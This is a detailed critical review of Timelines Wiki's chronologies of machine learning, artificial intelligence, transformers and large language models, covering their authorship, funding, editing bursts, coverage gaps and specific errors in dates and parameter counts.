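# Timelines Wiki's chronologies of machine learning, large language models and AI capabilities

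## What is Timelines Wiki, and who wrote its pages on AI technology?

Timelines Wiki is a small website of chronologies. Each page covers the history of one subject in a table, with one dated event per row. Issa Rice started the wiki and hosts it on his own web domain, and Vipul Naik pays for the writing. It is best known for its histories of AI safety and of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but it covers a much wider range of subjects. In April 2024, its list of pages to expand included bicycle transportation and mobile telephony.

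Timelines Wiki's four technical timelines cover machine learning, artificial intelligence, transformers and large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Most LLMs use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. *Timeline of Major LLMs and LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a panel for the Computer History Museum's chatbot gallery, traces the current wave of interest and investment in generative AI to Google's work on transformers in 2017 and 2018.

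Counts of parameters and tokens recur in the tables. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Tokens are the words or pieces of words into which developers split text before training a model on it, so their count measures the amount of training text. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of large language models* lists T5, a Google model from February 2020, with 11 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

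### Authors and dates

A note at the foot of each page names the person who wrote its first version. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of machine learning* lists "User:Issa", Rice's account. The *Artificial Intelligence Timeline* lists "User:Sebastian" and the language model page lists "Sebastian", both without a surname. The *Timeline of transformers* still has the placeholder "FIXME" instead of a name.

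| Page | First version by | When editors consulted the sources | Date of copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | User:Issa | June and September 2016; February–March 2020; March 2021 (charts); June–July 2023 | 11 June 2026 |
| Artificial intelligence | User:Sebastian | Mostly February–March 2020; some in 2022, 2023 and 2024 | 17 April 2026 |
| Transformers | FIXME | March 2023 | 17 June 2026 |
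| Large language models | Sebastian | March–October 2023; September 2024; December 2025 | 15 June 2026 |

The consultation dates come from the references, where a citation of a web page normally ends with the day the editor opened it. On these four pages the dates fall in clusters, which give a fair idea of when the work happened.

The machine learning page shows this best, because its layers are easy to tell apart. Its row on Thomas Bayes's 1763 essay cites a source retrieved on 15 June 2016. The rows on Pascal's arithmetic machine and Leibniz's binary code cite a Google history of the field, retrieved on 21 February 2020. The only reference in the summary table at the top dates from 5 July 2023. Rice's first version was probably the 2016 layer or something close to it. The note at the foot of the page covers only the first version, so it doesn't show who did the work in 2020 and 2023.

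Those 2016 dates are earlier than the usual start date given for the wiki. The Longterm Wiki, a separate reference site, puts the start of Timelines Wiki at 12 March 2017, nine months after the oldest references on the machine learning page. If that date is right, somebody gathered the first sources before the wiki existed and added them later. This would not be unusual, since editors often copy whole citations, including the retrieval date. The artificial intelligence page cites a 1985 piece on the Turing Institute, a Scottish laboratory, with a retrieval date of December 2013, and the transformers page cites OpenAI's paper on its first GPT model with a retrieval date of January 2021. Both dates are years away from those around them, so both citations were most likely copied from somewhere else. A single retrieval date is therefore weak evidence of when a row was added to the wiki, though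 a dozen from the same fortnight are much better evidence.

The language model page grew in three periods. Sebastian, or whoever worked with him, consulted most of the sources between March and October 2023. Three references, for the rows on Grok and Claude 2.1, date from a single day in September 2024. The rows on models from 2024 and 2025 rest almost entirely on sources opened in December 2025, so whoever wrote them was mostly recording launches in retrospect. Some edits came later still. The row on Apertus, a Swiss model released in September 2025, includes the news that a 2026 conference accepted its technical report, although both of the row's references are dated 11 December 2025.

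It is unclear who wrote the transformers page. Its references cluster in the weeks of March 2023 when work on the language model page began, and both pages cite the same company blog post about Nvidia's Megatron model, retrieved on 11 March. One person may well have started both pages, but the overlap is only a hint, since editors on the same wiki can borrow each other's references.

Neither the machine learning page nor the language model page has a timeline of deep learning in its list of related pages.

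### Payment and supervision

All four pages carry the line "Funding information for this timeline is available", including the transformers page, which lists no author. The line links to Naik's public record of contract work. None of the pages gives an amount.

Unlike Wikipedia, where volunteers mostly write about what interests them, Timelines Wiki gives a funder a say in which timelines get attention. A writer works on one timeline for a while and then moves to the next job. This is a plausible reason for the bursts of editing and the long gaps between them, though the retrieval dates alone cannot prove it.

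The working list of April 2024 gives some idea of how the supervision works. It has short instructions under each timeline, with a tick against those the writer has carried out. The instructions for the mobile telephony page were to add Wi-Fi calling and coverage in subways, both ticked, and the move to IPv6 (the newer system of internet addresses), not yet ticked. Another instruction was to give more prominence to Jessica Livingston, a founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, because she and her co-founder Paul Graham had both written that she did most of the vetting of founders' characters. One of the planned expansions has the note "Ask Issa for feedback" beside it, so Rice, who hosts the site and writes for it, also reviews other people's pages.

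Naik takes part in the editing as well as the financing. The closing notes of the language model page include a suggestion under his first name to give each model's name its own column and to add its number of parameters and its training data, either in the main table or in a separate one. The suggestion is ticked, and the main table now has all three columns. They are the most useful difference between this page and the other technical timelines.

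### The standard page

The language model page is also the fullest example of the wiki's usual layout. It opens with sample questions that show how to use the table. To learn which notable language models have appeared over the years, for example, the reader sorts the table by "Event type", finds the rows labelled "LLM launch", and reads off the models and their sizes. For other questions, the reader looks under "Early development", "Programming/training", "Application" and "Impact".

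The next part, the big picture, is a short table that summarizes the subject by period, which is enough for a reader who wants only a quick overview. The table for language models has three periods: early developments in the 1950s and 1960s, incremental progress from the 1970s to the 2000s, and the rise of large models from the 2010s.

The full timeline, the main table, takes up most of the page. For example, the row for BERT, a Google model, gives the date (11 October 2018), the name, the size (340 million parameters), the amount of training text (3.3 billion words), the event type ("LLM launch") and a paragraph of description with numbered references to the sources. The columns vary by page. The artificial intelligence page has one for country, and the machine learning page has one for a short caption. Sorting depends on the event type, which many rows on the older pages lack.

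Some pages have charts below the table. On the language model page, one chart shows Google searches for the topic from January 2023 to December 2025, and another shows views of the Wikipedia article from February to November 2025. The machine learning page also has a third kind, from Google's Ngram Viewer, which plots how often a phrase occurs in printed books, here from 1950 to 2019. The charts are still images that don't update, so the search chart on the machine learning page stops in March 2021. They measure public attention to a phrase, not progress in the technology. The artificial intelligence and transformers pages have no charts.

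The closing notes cover who wrote the first version of the page, where to send comments, what is still missing and how editors plan to keep the page up to date. Much of this is unfinished. On all four pages, the section for comments contains only the word "FIXME", and the section headed "Timeline update strategy" is empty. The lists of missing material are longer but rough. The machine learning page lists about thirty items, nearly all of them links to other histories of machine learning that someone could search for events.

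Some pages lack some parts. The machine learning page has no sample questions, and the artificial intelligence page has only the heading and an introductory sentence for them. The transformers page has only a one-line introduction before the full timeline.

Each timeline on Timelines Wiki can have a talk page. *Talk:Timeline of large language models* has an "Extended Timeline" of events that editors removed from the main table. In the January 2026 copy, the first event is an April 2018 paper on Marian, a machine translation program. Moving these rows to the talk page shortens the main table and preserves the editors' research. An event missing from the main table may therefore be one that an editor considered and set aside.

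### Why counting rows does not measure history

The tables sort events by year and type, which makes the events easy to count, but the counts may not reflect real trends. The clearest warning about this is in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*, in the copy of 14 June 2026. According to the warning, the events need not be a representative sample, because those that are better documented, easier to find or easier to date turn up more often. Readers should therefore not conclude from the table that, for instance, "OpenAI pursued more partnerships in 2023 than in 2024". The warning begins "As with all timelines on this wiki", so it covers the whole wiki, but none of the four technical timelines repeats it, and readers who reach one of them from a search engine will not see it.

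The transformers page shows how large the distortion can be. Ten of its 24 rows describe papers from March 2023, including two on methods for removing haze from photographs. Only one row covers 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. This imbalance reflects when the author was working on the page, rather than how much happened in each period. The list of missing material links to a preprint server's search results for "transformer", opened at result 250, and it looks as if the author was going through new papers in bulk, picking some out and then stopping.

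Ease of dating also distorts the record, though less obviously. The artificial intelligence page has five rows for 1987, and three of them give only the name of an academic journal, whose founding year is easy to look up. None of the five mentions the second "AI winter", a much more important development that began in 1987 according to the big picture on the same page. Investors and governments stopped funding AI research in that period, but their loss of confidence is harder to date than the founding of a journal.

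## How well do the machine learning, artificial intelligence and transformer timelines cover their subjects?

All three pages end well before the present, and each covers its period unevenly, for different reasons. The counts below come from the same April and June 2026 copies used earlier.

| Page | Rows | First event | Last event | Rows with an event type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 121 | Pascal's calculator, 1642 | CellCognition software, 1 May 2017 | About 40 |
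| Artificial intelligence | 278 | Aristotle's logic, 4th century BC | GPT-3, June 2020 | 128 |
| Transformers | 24 | The transformer, June 2017 | CoLT5 model, 17 March 2023 | 3 |

### Machine learning

Timelines Wiki's machine learning page starts long before machine learning existed. Its early rows mix statistics, such as Legendre's least squares method, with precursors of computing, such as Jacquard's punched-card loom and Babbage's unbuilt engine. Some of the rows have only a weak connection to machine learning. The row on Pascal's calculator, which he built for his father, a tax collector, also includes the US tax service's current use of machine learning against tax evasion. The page lists John Snow's map of cholera deaths in London in 1854 as an early success for the nearest-neighbor algorithm, which classifies a new case by looking at the most similar known cases.

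Coverage of the 1940s to the 1990s is much better. Rows cover the perceptron (a simple neural network from 1957), the 1969 book that described its limits, and support vector machines and random forests, two widely used methods from 1995. Backpropagation, which corrects a neural network's connections by working backwards from its errors, gets five rows between 1970 and 1986. These repeat each other a good deal, but they show that several people contributed to the idea.

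Software takes up much of the table after 2000. "Software release" is the most common event type on the page, with 12 rows to 11 for "Discovery". That count omits scikit-learn and PyTorch, two of the best-known programs, because their rows have no event type. A reader who sorts the table to find software will see Accord.NET and Apache SINGA but miss scikit-learn and PyTorch.

Timelines Wiki's *Talk:Timeline of machine learning*, in the copy of 10 April 2026, lists more software, with 12 of its 16 rows labeled "Software release". Nine of the 16 subjects also have rows in the main table, so if an editor meant to remove them from it, the removal is incomplete. Some of the dates look wrong. Encog, a programming framework, is dated 2008 in the main table and 1 September 2017 on the talk page. KNIME, a data analysis program, has a release date of 5 February 2020, about a month before the editor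 visited its website. The 2017 and 2020 dates are probably those of the newest version when the editor looked.

The talk page also has the only row for ResNet, a 2015 image-recognition network described in a quotation there as "a major advancement". ResNet would have been a better choice for the main table than PayPal's fraud detection, which has a row for the same year.

The last row of the main table is dated a month before Google researchers described the transformer. It gives only the name "CellCognition", a program for analyzing microscope images of cells. The page therefore doesn't cover the transformer or any large language model, although its "big picture" section describes a modern era running from the 2000s to the "present".

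### The text shared with Wikipedia

Wikipedia has a page with the same title and much of the same text. About 30 captions match, including "Machines Playing Checkers", "Leap in Face Recognition" and "Beating Humans in Go". Many references also match, down to access dates such as 13 June 2016 for Legendre's book and 16 June 2016 for MNIST, a database of handwritten digits.

The text almost certainly went from Wikipedia to Timelines Wiki, which probably did not exist in June 2016. Naik says in *Sponsored Wikipedia editing* that he paid people from 2015 to write Wikipedia pages, including timelines of Reddit and Uber, and that in 2016 he experimented with paying Rice by the article. The scheme ended in March 2017 after causing controversy among Wikipedia's editors, and some of the work moved to Timelines Wiki.

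It is less clear who wrote the Wikipedia text. Vipul Naik's contract work portal gives Rice's Wikipedia username as "Riceissa", and Rice is the most likely author of the rows from June 2016. But Naik does not mention the machine learning page in his account, and Rice may not have been the only author. Five rows, including those on Stanford's obstacle-avoiding cart and the chess computer Deep Blue, cite a Forbes article accessed on 28 September 2016. In these references, the date is in a different format from the others and the author, Bernard Marr, is listed as "Marr, Marr", which suggests a second editor. If so, the note crediting "User:Issa" with the first version covers some text that Rice only copied. Wikipedia allows copying with credit, but the closing notes of the Timelines Wiki page do not mention Wikipedia.

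The two pages have since diverged. Wikipedia's is less than half as long, at 52 rows, but it reaches 2024 and includes the transformer, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and DeepMind's protein structure predictor, AlphaFold. It also has two important rows from before 2017 that Timelines Wiki lacks. One covers ImageNet, the large collection of labeled photographs on which researchers tested image recognition, and the other covers word2vec, a 2013 method for turning words into numbers. Timelines Wiki is stronger on software, conferences and the history of computing, but Wikipedia's page now covers the main ideas in machine learning better.

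### Artificial intelligence

The artificial intelligence page is the longest of the three and has the widest scope. It covers fiction and philosophy as well as programs and robots. It has rows for *Gulliver's Travels* (1726), in which a machine lets uneducated people write learned books, and for the 1921 play that introduced the word "robot". Its coverage is strongest for the 1950s to the 1970s, when most researchers were writing programs that reasoned with explicit rules and symbols. Individual doctoral dissertations often have their own rows. The machine learning page has hardly anything on this work.

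All 104 rows up to the 1972 entry for Prolog, a programming language, have an event type, but only 24 of the 174 rows after it do. Whoever added the event types seems to have worked down from the top and stopped partway.

Also, 35 of the rows from 1974 onwards only name an organization, conference, journal or other item, without saying what happened. One row from 2016 reads "Active Intelligence Pte Ltd", with a date, a country (Singapore) and a reference to a business directory. The date is presumably when the company was registered.

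Repetition is another problem. The Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, has three rows for 1955 and 1956. SAINT, which solved calculus problems, has two for 1961. The chatbot ELIZA has three, and the first national conference of the American Association of Artificial Intelligence has two.

The duplicate rows came from different sources. One SAINT row cites "A Very Short History Of Artificial Intelligence (AI)" from Forbes, and the other cites "A Brief History of AI" from a website called AITopics. The three Logic Theorist rows cite three different sets of general histories. The writer, probably the Sebastian Sanchez whom Naik recruited for his Wikipedia project in 2016, must have gone through one history after another and added each one's events as new rows, and nobody merged the duplicates afterwards.

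Most of these repeats matter only to someone who is counting, but in some cases the dates conflict:

- A neural network wins a German traffic-sign contest with 99.46% accuracy in 2011, and again, in nearly the same words, in 2017.
- A program called BioMind outperforms radiologists on breast cancer scans, by 99% to 96%, in both 2011 and 2018. Both rows cite the same book.
- Google secretly begins work on a self-driving car in 2009 and then again in 2014.

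The table ends with two rows for 2020, one for Agent57, a DeepMind program that beat humans at 57 Atari games, and one for OpenAI's GPT-3, the only large language model on the page. The 23 rows for 2017 to 2019 include a Saudi AI art competition and 6,000 new craters on the moon, but not the transformer, BERT or GPT-2. The page therefore omits the start of the development that led to GPT-3.

### Transformers

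The transformers page happens to start in June 2017, the month after the machine learning page stops. Its first 12 rows run to June 2022 and are reasonable as a bare list. They cover the original transformer, OpenAI's first three GPT models, BERT, and several large models from Facebook, Nvidia and Microsoft.

The level of detail, however, has little to do with a subject's importance. Five of these rows in the table draw on a single web article about Nvidia's Megatron and related models. The table therefore includes the size of the training text for Facebook's Fairseq, 453 gigabytes, and how much came from each collection. GPT-3 gets one short sentence and no reference. The 2017 row on the transformer also has no reference, and it leaves out the paper's title and authors.

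The other 12 rows describe research papers from 15 February to 17 March 2023. They include the two on removing haze from photographs, and one each on diagnosing depression from EEG recordings (measurements of electrical activity in the brain), predicting which tweets will go viral, and a type of camera that records only changes in a scene. The papers have little in common except that they use transformers.

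That is what a search for the word "transformer" would turn up, and the page's notes link to such a search. The dates also fit, since nine of the 12 papers fall between 7 and 13 March, the same week the editor was opening sources for the page. The page omits GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March, three days before the last row.

The page also has substantive errors. Its only attempt to explain what a transformer is, in the row on depression, calls transformers "modified recursive neural networks". This is nearly the opposite of the truth, because the 2017 design was new in doing away with recurrence, the word-by-word processing of earlier language networks. Another row dates Google's Switch Transformer, which sends each piece of text to one of several specialist sub-networks, to June 2022. That is the date of a software release. The row cites an explanation of the design from May 2021,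 so the model was at least a year old when the software came out.

### Errors and sources

Comparing two of Timelines Wiki's pages reveals some errors. The machine learning page dates DeepMind's founding to 2014, which is the year Google bought it. The artificial intelligence page gives the correct year, 2010, and cites DeepMind's own website. The machine learning page also dates the creation of ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to 1940. Work on ENIAC began in 1943, and its builders presented it to the public in February 1946. The artificial intelligence page gives 1946.

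The third error concerns AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. According to the machine learning page, it won "all five games" of a competition, and the row names Lee Sedol as its first opponent. In fact, AlphaGo beat Lee by four games to one in March 2016. The mistake probably comes from confusing that match with the one in October 2015, when AlphaGo won all five games against Fan Hui, the European champion. One of the row's two sources, Marr's Forbes article, came out on 19 February 2016, before the match with Lee.

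The machine learning page is sometimes the more accurate one. It correctly dates the chatbot Eugene Goostman's best-known performance, when a third of the judges took it for a human, to 2014, while the artificial intelligence page lists it as fooling judges in 2011.

The rows with the errors on DeepMind, ENIAC and AlphaGo cite only popular histories of machine learning. Three of these histories, from Forbes and the websites Dataversity and JavaTpoint, account for 44 citations on the page. The rows shared with Wikipedia are the oldest part of the page and also the most reliable, because most of them have better sources, such as the original papers on backpropagation (1986), support vector machines (1995) and the perceptron (1958).

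Old versions of the page show that, around 24 February 2020, an editor pasted quotations from the popular histories beside existing rows, often adding no new information. For example, the row on the Stanford cart was already based on Marr's article, and the editor added a quotation from the same article that made the same point. Somebody later rewrote most of the quotations as ordinary prose and, in doing so, added details that the quotations did not contain.

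For example, in the version of 24 February 2020, Timelines Wiki quotes a report that a University of Chicago system examined 22,000 mammograms and detected cancer 52% more accurately than radiologists. The current row omits the 22,000, adds that the study appeared in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, and has no reference. The 2020 quotation about Paul Werbos, a pioneer of backpropagation, does not name a journal, but the current 1981 row has him publishing in *Mathematics of Control, Signals, and Systems*, which did not start until 1988.

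The two rows on Google's 2012 experiment with cats on YouTube have a similar problem. The first correctly describes the network as learning from unlabeled images. The point of the experiment was that nobody had told the network what a cat was. But the second row describes it as learning from "manually labeled videos". The first row cites the researchers' paper, which has "Unsupervised Learning" in its title, while the second cites only Forbes.

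The rewriting probably dates from the summer of 2023, when the newest references were added. Some of it is padding. The row on pandas, a data analysis library, mentions twice that "a wide range of companies and organizations" use it, and the row on spaCy, a language processing library, has almost the same sentence. Stock phrases and plausible but false details were typical of chatbots in 2023, so a chatbot may have drafted these passages, though nothing on the page confirms it.

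The artificial intelligence page depends even more on general histories. It cites the AITopics article 62 times and the Forbes one 57 times. Ten more citations lead to an error message because an editor removed or never entered the source's details. For the Allen Institute for AI, the references are its pages on the job sites Glassdoor and LinkedIn.

All 12 rows from early 2023 on the transformers page cite the research paper they describe. By that measure they are the best-sourced rows on any of the three pages, but most describe papers that a history of transformers could omit.

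## How complete and accurate is the timeline of large language models?

Timelines Wiki's language model page is the most up-to-date of its four technical timelines. The table in the 15 June 2026 copy has 148 rows. The first describes a 1954 system from IBM and Georgetown University that translated Russian phrases into English, and the last describes OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from 11 December 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models, including Google's Gemini 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

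| Year | Rows | Rows labeled "LLM launch" |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2018 | 7 | 0 |
| 2018 | 1 | 1 |
| 2019 | 10 | 10 |
| 2020 | 10 | 7 |
| 2021 | 14 | 13 |
| 2022 | 24 | 23 |
| 2023 | 56 | 35 |
| 2024 | 14 | 0 |
| 2025 | 12 | 0 |

The number of rows drops after 2023 because of how editors worked on the page, not because the field slowed down. *Timeline of AI and language models* (2026), a list of milestones by the AI consultant Alan D. Thompson, has 12 models for 2023 and 21 for 2025. On the wiki, 30 of the 56 rows for 2023 are dated February or March, around the time work on the page began, and eight of those are dated 27 or 28 February.

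### From research papers to product launches

Many of the rows up to mid-2023 summarize a single research paper. Twenty-eight of them begin with "A paper", the last being the May 2023 row for Gorilla, a model that writes commands for other software. The rows for late February 2023 look like a sample of that week's preprints. One paper uses language models to score the emotions in people's reports of their dreams, and another uses them to judge how well a second AI system is behaving. These rows read like shortened abstracts, repeating the authors' claims to have beaten earlier methods but rarely mentioning whether anyone took up the work.

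From 2024 onwards, all 26 rows are about model releases, and some are very long. The row for DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, runs to about 300 words. It covers the model's license and reported training cost, the 17% fall in Nvidia's share price a week later, the questions R1 raised about American export controls, and OpenAI's suspicion that DeepSeek had trained it on the output of OpenAI's models. The similarly informative row for GPT-4.5 describes the model's mostly critical reception and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "a giant expensive model".

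Ten of the 26 rows are much shorter, and nine of those cite only the developer. The row for Claude 3, for example, describes its largest version, Opus, as delivering "frontier-level intelligence" and cites only Anthropic's announcement. The long rows may come from a later rewrite that didn't include the rest. One long row, on the Swiss model Apertus, contains the 2026 news mentioned earlier.

The long rows are better history than the old summaries because they explain why a release mattered. But the page now has separate rows for fewer kinds of events. Its last row labeled "Application" is from March 2023, its last labeled "Impact" is from September 2023, and its last on training methods is from October 2023. The page records any effects of later models only in the rows for their releases, so a reader who sorts the table for "Impact" will not find the fall in Nvidia's share price.

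### Why the suggested search misses recent models

The page's sample questions suggest searching for "LLM launch", which returns 89 rows, from BERT in October 2018 to Claude 2.1 in November 2023. The search misses every model from 2024 and 2025 because editors started using other labels. Of the 26 later rows, 18 are labeled "Model release", six "Open-weight release" (for models that anyone can download), and one "Model announcement", while the row for Gemini 1.5 has no label.

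The search also misses three earlier models: Gopher and Grok, which have no event type, and Cerebras-GPT, which has the only "Open sourcing" label. But the 89 rows include DALL-E 2, which generates images, and two models that appear twice. Amazon's AlexaTM has rows for August and November 2022, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research group EleutherAI, has rows for April 2022 and March 2023. The second GPT-NeoX row cites a page that an editor opened on 20 March 2023, so the row's date is probably the month of that visit.

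The newer labels are also inconsistent. R1, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Apertus are labeled "Model release", though all are downloadable according to their rows. A reader who sorts for "Open-weight release" will therefore find DeepSeek-V3 but miss R1, which DeepSeek built on V3.

Another sample question refers to rows on applications in dream analysis, psycholinguistics, human-robot interaction and nuclear medicine. The table has the first three but not the last, probably because an editor deleted it without updating the question. The 11 rows on the talk page in the January 2026 copy don't include a nuclear medicine row either, so the talk page may not list everything editors removed.

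### What is missing

The main table has no rows for five of OpenAI's most important releases. Other lists do include them:

| Release | Date | Computer History Museum | Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| o1 | September 2024 | Ends before this date | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Ends before this date | Yes |

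None of the five is on the timeline's talk page, so there is no sign that an editor added and later removed them. Some rows on the talk page cover less important items than these, such as a paper on using ChatGPT to help design games. Another row covers the paper behind DeepMind's Chinchilla, a model that still has a row in the main table.

The most surprising omission is the launch of ChatGPT. The Computer History Museum credits ChatGPT with making people outside Silicon Valley aware of chatbots based on language models and with sending OpenAI's competitors, particularly Google, rushing to respond. The wiki's table does include the creation of Wikipedia's article on large language models, on 13 March 2023. Many other rows mention ChatGPT. According to one dated September 2022, Google planned to use its Sparrow chatbot as a response to ChatGPT, which did not come out until two months later.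 The launch may be missing because ChatGPT has a separate timeline, which is in the list of related pages.

The omission of o1 makes the later rows harder to follow. OpenAI designed o1 to work through a problem at length before answering, and other companies soon copied the approach. According to the row for Gemini 2.5 Pro, o1 pioneered this approach in public, but the first model of this kind with its own row is R1. Similarly, according to the row for GPT-5.1, OpenAI was responding to complaints that GPT-5 felt emotionally flat, but the table never introduces GPT-5.

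GPT-2 appears in the summary table at the top and in several other rows as a point of comparison, but it has no row of its own, so the page leaves out an important episode. According to the museum, OpenAI's safety researchers were worried enough about the model that the company held back the full version for nine months.

Even 2023, with its 56 rows, has serious gaps. There are no rows between 11 July and 9 September, so the page omits Meta's release of Llama 2 in July. It also omits the launch of Claude 2 that month. Llama 2 does appear in an October row, which describes how Microsoft researchers made the model forget the Harry Potter books.

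For 2025, the wiki has only eight of the 21 models on Thompson's list. The missing 13 include Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 3 and Qwen3. The wiki does mention Gemini 3's strong benchmark results in its row for GPT-5.2, as the reason OpenAI brought that release forward. It also has four 2025 models that Thompson leaves out: Gemma 3, Grok 4, Apertus and DeepSeek-V3.2.

Neither of the other lists is a perfect standard. Thompson includes mostly Western models and omits GPT-4o, which the wiki covers well. The museum dates the start of the Canadian company Cohere to December 2022, but the wiki lists a new Cohere model in February 2022. Thompson's list is also not fully independent of the wiki, because the wiki's editors took several figures from his website. Their notes on missing material link to his timeline, so they already had a list with all five OpenAI releases.

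### Parameters and training data

Readers should check the figures in the columns for parameters and training data before using them. The best ones, mostly for models from 2020 to 2023, come from one paper, *A Survey of Large Language Models* by Wayne Xin Zhao and colleagues (2023), which the page cites 54 times. Many of these are correct, including 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla, but an editor seems to have miscopied others. The row for Google's LaMDA gives 173 billion parameters, but the model had 137 billion, the figure on Thompson's list.

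Three of the training data figures are wrong by a factor of a thousand:

- BLOOM, an open model built by hundreds of researchers, has 366 trillion tokens in the table. The correct figure is 366 billion. If the table were right, BLOOM would have had about 24 times as much training text as Llama 3, which came out two years later.
- YaLM 100B, from the Russian company Yandex, has 1.7 billion bytes in the data column but 1.7 terabytes, or 1.7 trillion bytes, in the description beside it.
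- Gemini has a range from 60 billion to 100 trillion tokens. The description gives 60 to 100 trillion.

The figure of 45 trillion bytes for GPT-3 is also misleading because it is the amount of raw web text OpenAI started with. Filtering left only about 570 billion bytes.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4, the training data column gives the context window, which is how much text a model can handle at once (about 200,000 and 256,000 tokens), instead of the amount of training data. Other rows measure training data in words, bytes or tokens, so readers cannot compare them directly. The model size column also mixes formats, such as "175,000,000,000" for GPT-3 and "405B" for Llama 3.1, which makes it unreliable for sorting.

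The row for Llama 4 gives about 17 billion parameters for the smaller version, Scout, but that counts only the parameters Scout uses for each token. Scout is a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time, and it has 109 billion in total. The row for DeepSeek-V3 is clearer because it gives both numbers, 671 billion in total and 37 billion in use.

### Disclosed sizes and outside estimates

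Some companies publish the size of their models and others keep it secret. The main table often puts outsiders' guesses in the same column as official figures, without marking the difference:

| Model | Size on the page | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | Disclosed by OpenAI |
| PaLM | 540 billion | Disclosed by Google |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
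| GPT-4 | 1.76 trillion in the main table, about 1.8 trillion in the ranking | Outside estimates |
| Gemini | 7 to 10 trillion in the main table, 1.5 trillion in the ranking | Outside estimates |
| Claude (first version) | 52 billion | Outside source; the row also calls the size undisclosed |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | "~200B+ estimated" | Estimate with no source |

The GPT-4 figure in the main table comes from an article on Medium, a website where anyone can publish. The Computer History Museum gives the same number but marks it as an estimate. The figure for Claude may come from confusing the product with Anthropic's earlier research models. Thompson lists two of those, from 2021 and 2022, with 52 billion parameters each.

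Both figures for Gemini come from Thompson's website, which an editor consulted in September 2023 and again in December 2025. The first was a forecast. Its row is labeled "LLM launch" and dated September 2023, but the text describes a release that Thompson expected in October. Google released Gemini in December 2023, and nobody replaced the forecast with the actual launch.

### The size ranking

A ranking below the main table lists 14 models by number of parameters, as of December 2025. It is a poor summary of the table. It omits Fairseq, DeepSeek-V3 and GShard, which would come fifth, seventh and eighth by the page's own figures. It also omits Yuan 1.0, a Chinese model with 245 billion parameters, which is larger than the models ranked tenth and eleventh, BLOOM and GPT-3.

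SpikeGPT, an experimental model designed to save energy, ranks last with 260 million parameters. More than 70 models in the main table are larger, and the model ranked just above it, Meta's first LLaMA, is 250 times its size. There is no obvious reason to include SpikeGPT in the ranking, and a reader could easily mistake it for the fourteenth-largest language model in the world.

The size column is headed "Estimated parameters", which makes official figures look like guesses. Only GPT-4 has a separate note saying that its size is an estimate, although Gemini's is also an estimate. Some sources are odd choices. For example, for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the timeline cites a third-party chat website's page about the 8-billion-parameter version.

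Even with better data, the ranking would be imperfect because it mixes two kinds of model. GLaM and PanGu-Σ are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, while PaLM and Llama 3.1 use all of theirs. GLaM has more than twice as many parameters as PaLM, but it does not necessarily need more computing power to produce each token.

### Dates and descriptions

Some dates are wrong, and others are the dates of sources rather than releases. The table dates Wu Dao, a Chinese model with 1.75 trillion parameters, to 11 January 2021. The museum and Thompson both date that version to June, and the wiki's own source is a news article from 2 June. The table dates BLOOM to November 2022, when a paper about it was published, but the model came out four months earlier. The date for GPT-4 is two days late.

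The row for Dolly 2.0, from the software company Databricks, mixes details of two models. The name and the size of 12 billion parameters are correct for Dolly 2.0, which was released on 12 April 2023. The date, 24 March, and the description, which mentions a 6-billion-parameter base, belong to the original Dolly.

The row for AssistGPT, a system for answering questions about images and videos, wrongly credits it to OpenAI. A group led by Mike Zheng Shou at the National University of Singapore developed it with researchers at Microsoft. The row cites the correct paper, so the editor may have assumed that anything with "GPT" in its name was OpenAI's.

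Two other descriptions contain technical errors. The row for Nvidia's Megatron-LM says that training the 8.3-billion-parameter model took 53 minutes, but that was Nvidia's record for training BERT, which is about 24 times smaller. The second of two rows on GPT-3 describes "few-shot learning" as training a model on a large body of text and then fine-tuning it, or training it further, for a specific task. The GPT-3 paper was important because it showed that a large enough model could often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning.

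## How do the technical timelines relate to the wiki's AI safety and company timelines?

Timelines Wiki spreads the history of AI over more than 20 pages, so the four technical timelines are only a small part of it. Most of the other pages cover a single company, product or organization:

| Subject | Pages |
|---|---|
| Technology | Artificial intelligence, machine learning, transformers, large language models, robotics |
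| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral AI, xAI |
| Products | ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Copilot, Google Bard, Google Gemini, Grok |
| Safety | AI safety, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Future of Humanity Institute, Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Future of Life Institute |
| Forecasts | AI timelines |

The technical timelines overlap with those on AI safety and companies. The *Timeline of AI safety* introduces Anthropic under May 2021 as "a new AI safety organization", while the language model page introduces it under March 2023 as a start-up with a chatbot. Both descriptions are fair, but each page covers only part of the company's history. The safety page includes the founders' departure from OpenAI and the first $704 million of investment, and the language model page lists most of the models. Some organizations' pages also cover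 topics beyond AI. The *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, for example, includes the institute's policy work on biotechnology and nuclear weapons.

### Which pages link to each other

The 15 June 2026 copy of Timelines Wiki's language model page lists 13 related timelines. Ten cover companies and products, three cover technology, and none covers safety or forecasting. The list includes Anthropic and Google's chatbots Bard and Gemini, but not Google DeepMind.

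The safety page links to language models, machine learning, artificial intelligence and robotics as related subjects, but not to transformers. It dates from 2017 and the language model page from 2023, so somebody must have added the language model link later. Nobody seems to have added a link from the language model page to the safety page, so a reader who starts with language models could easily miss the safety timeline.

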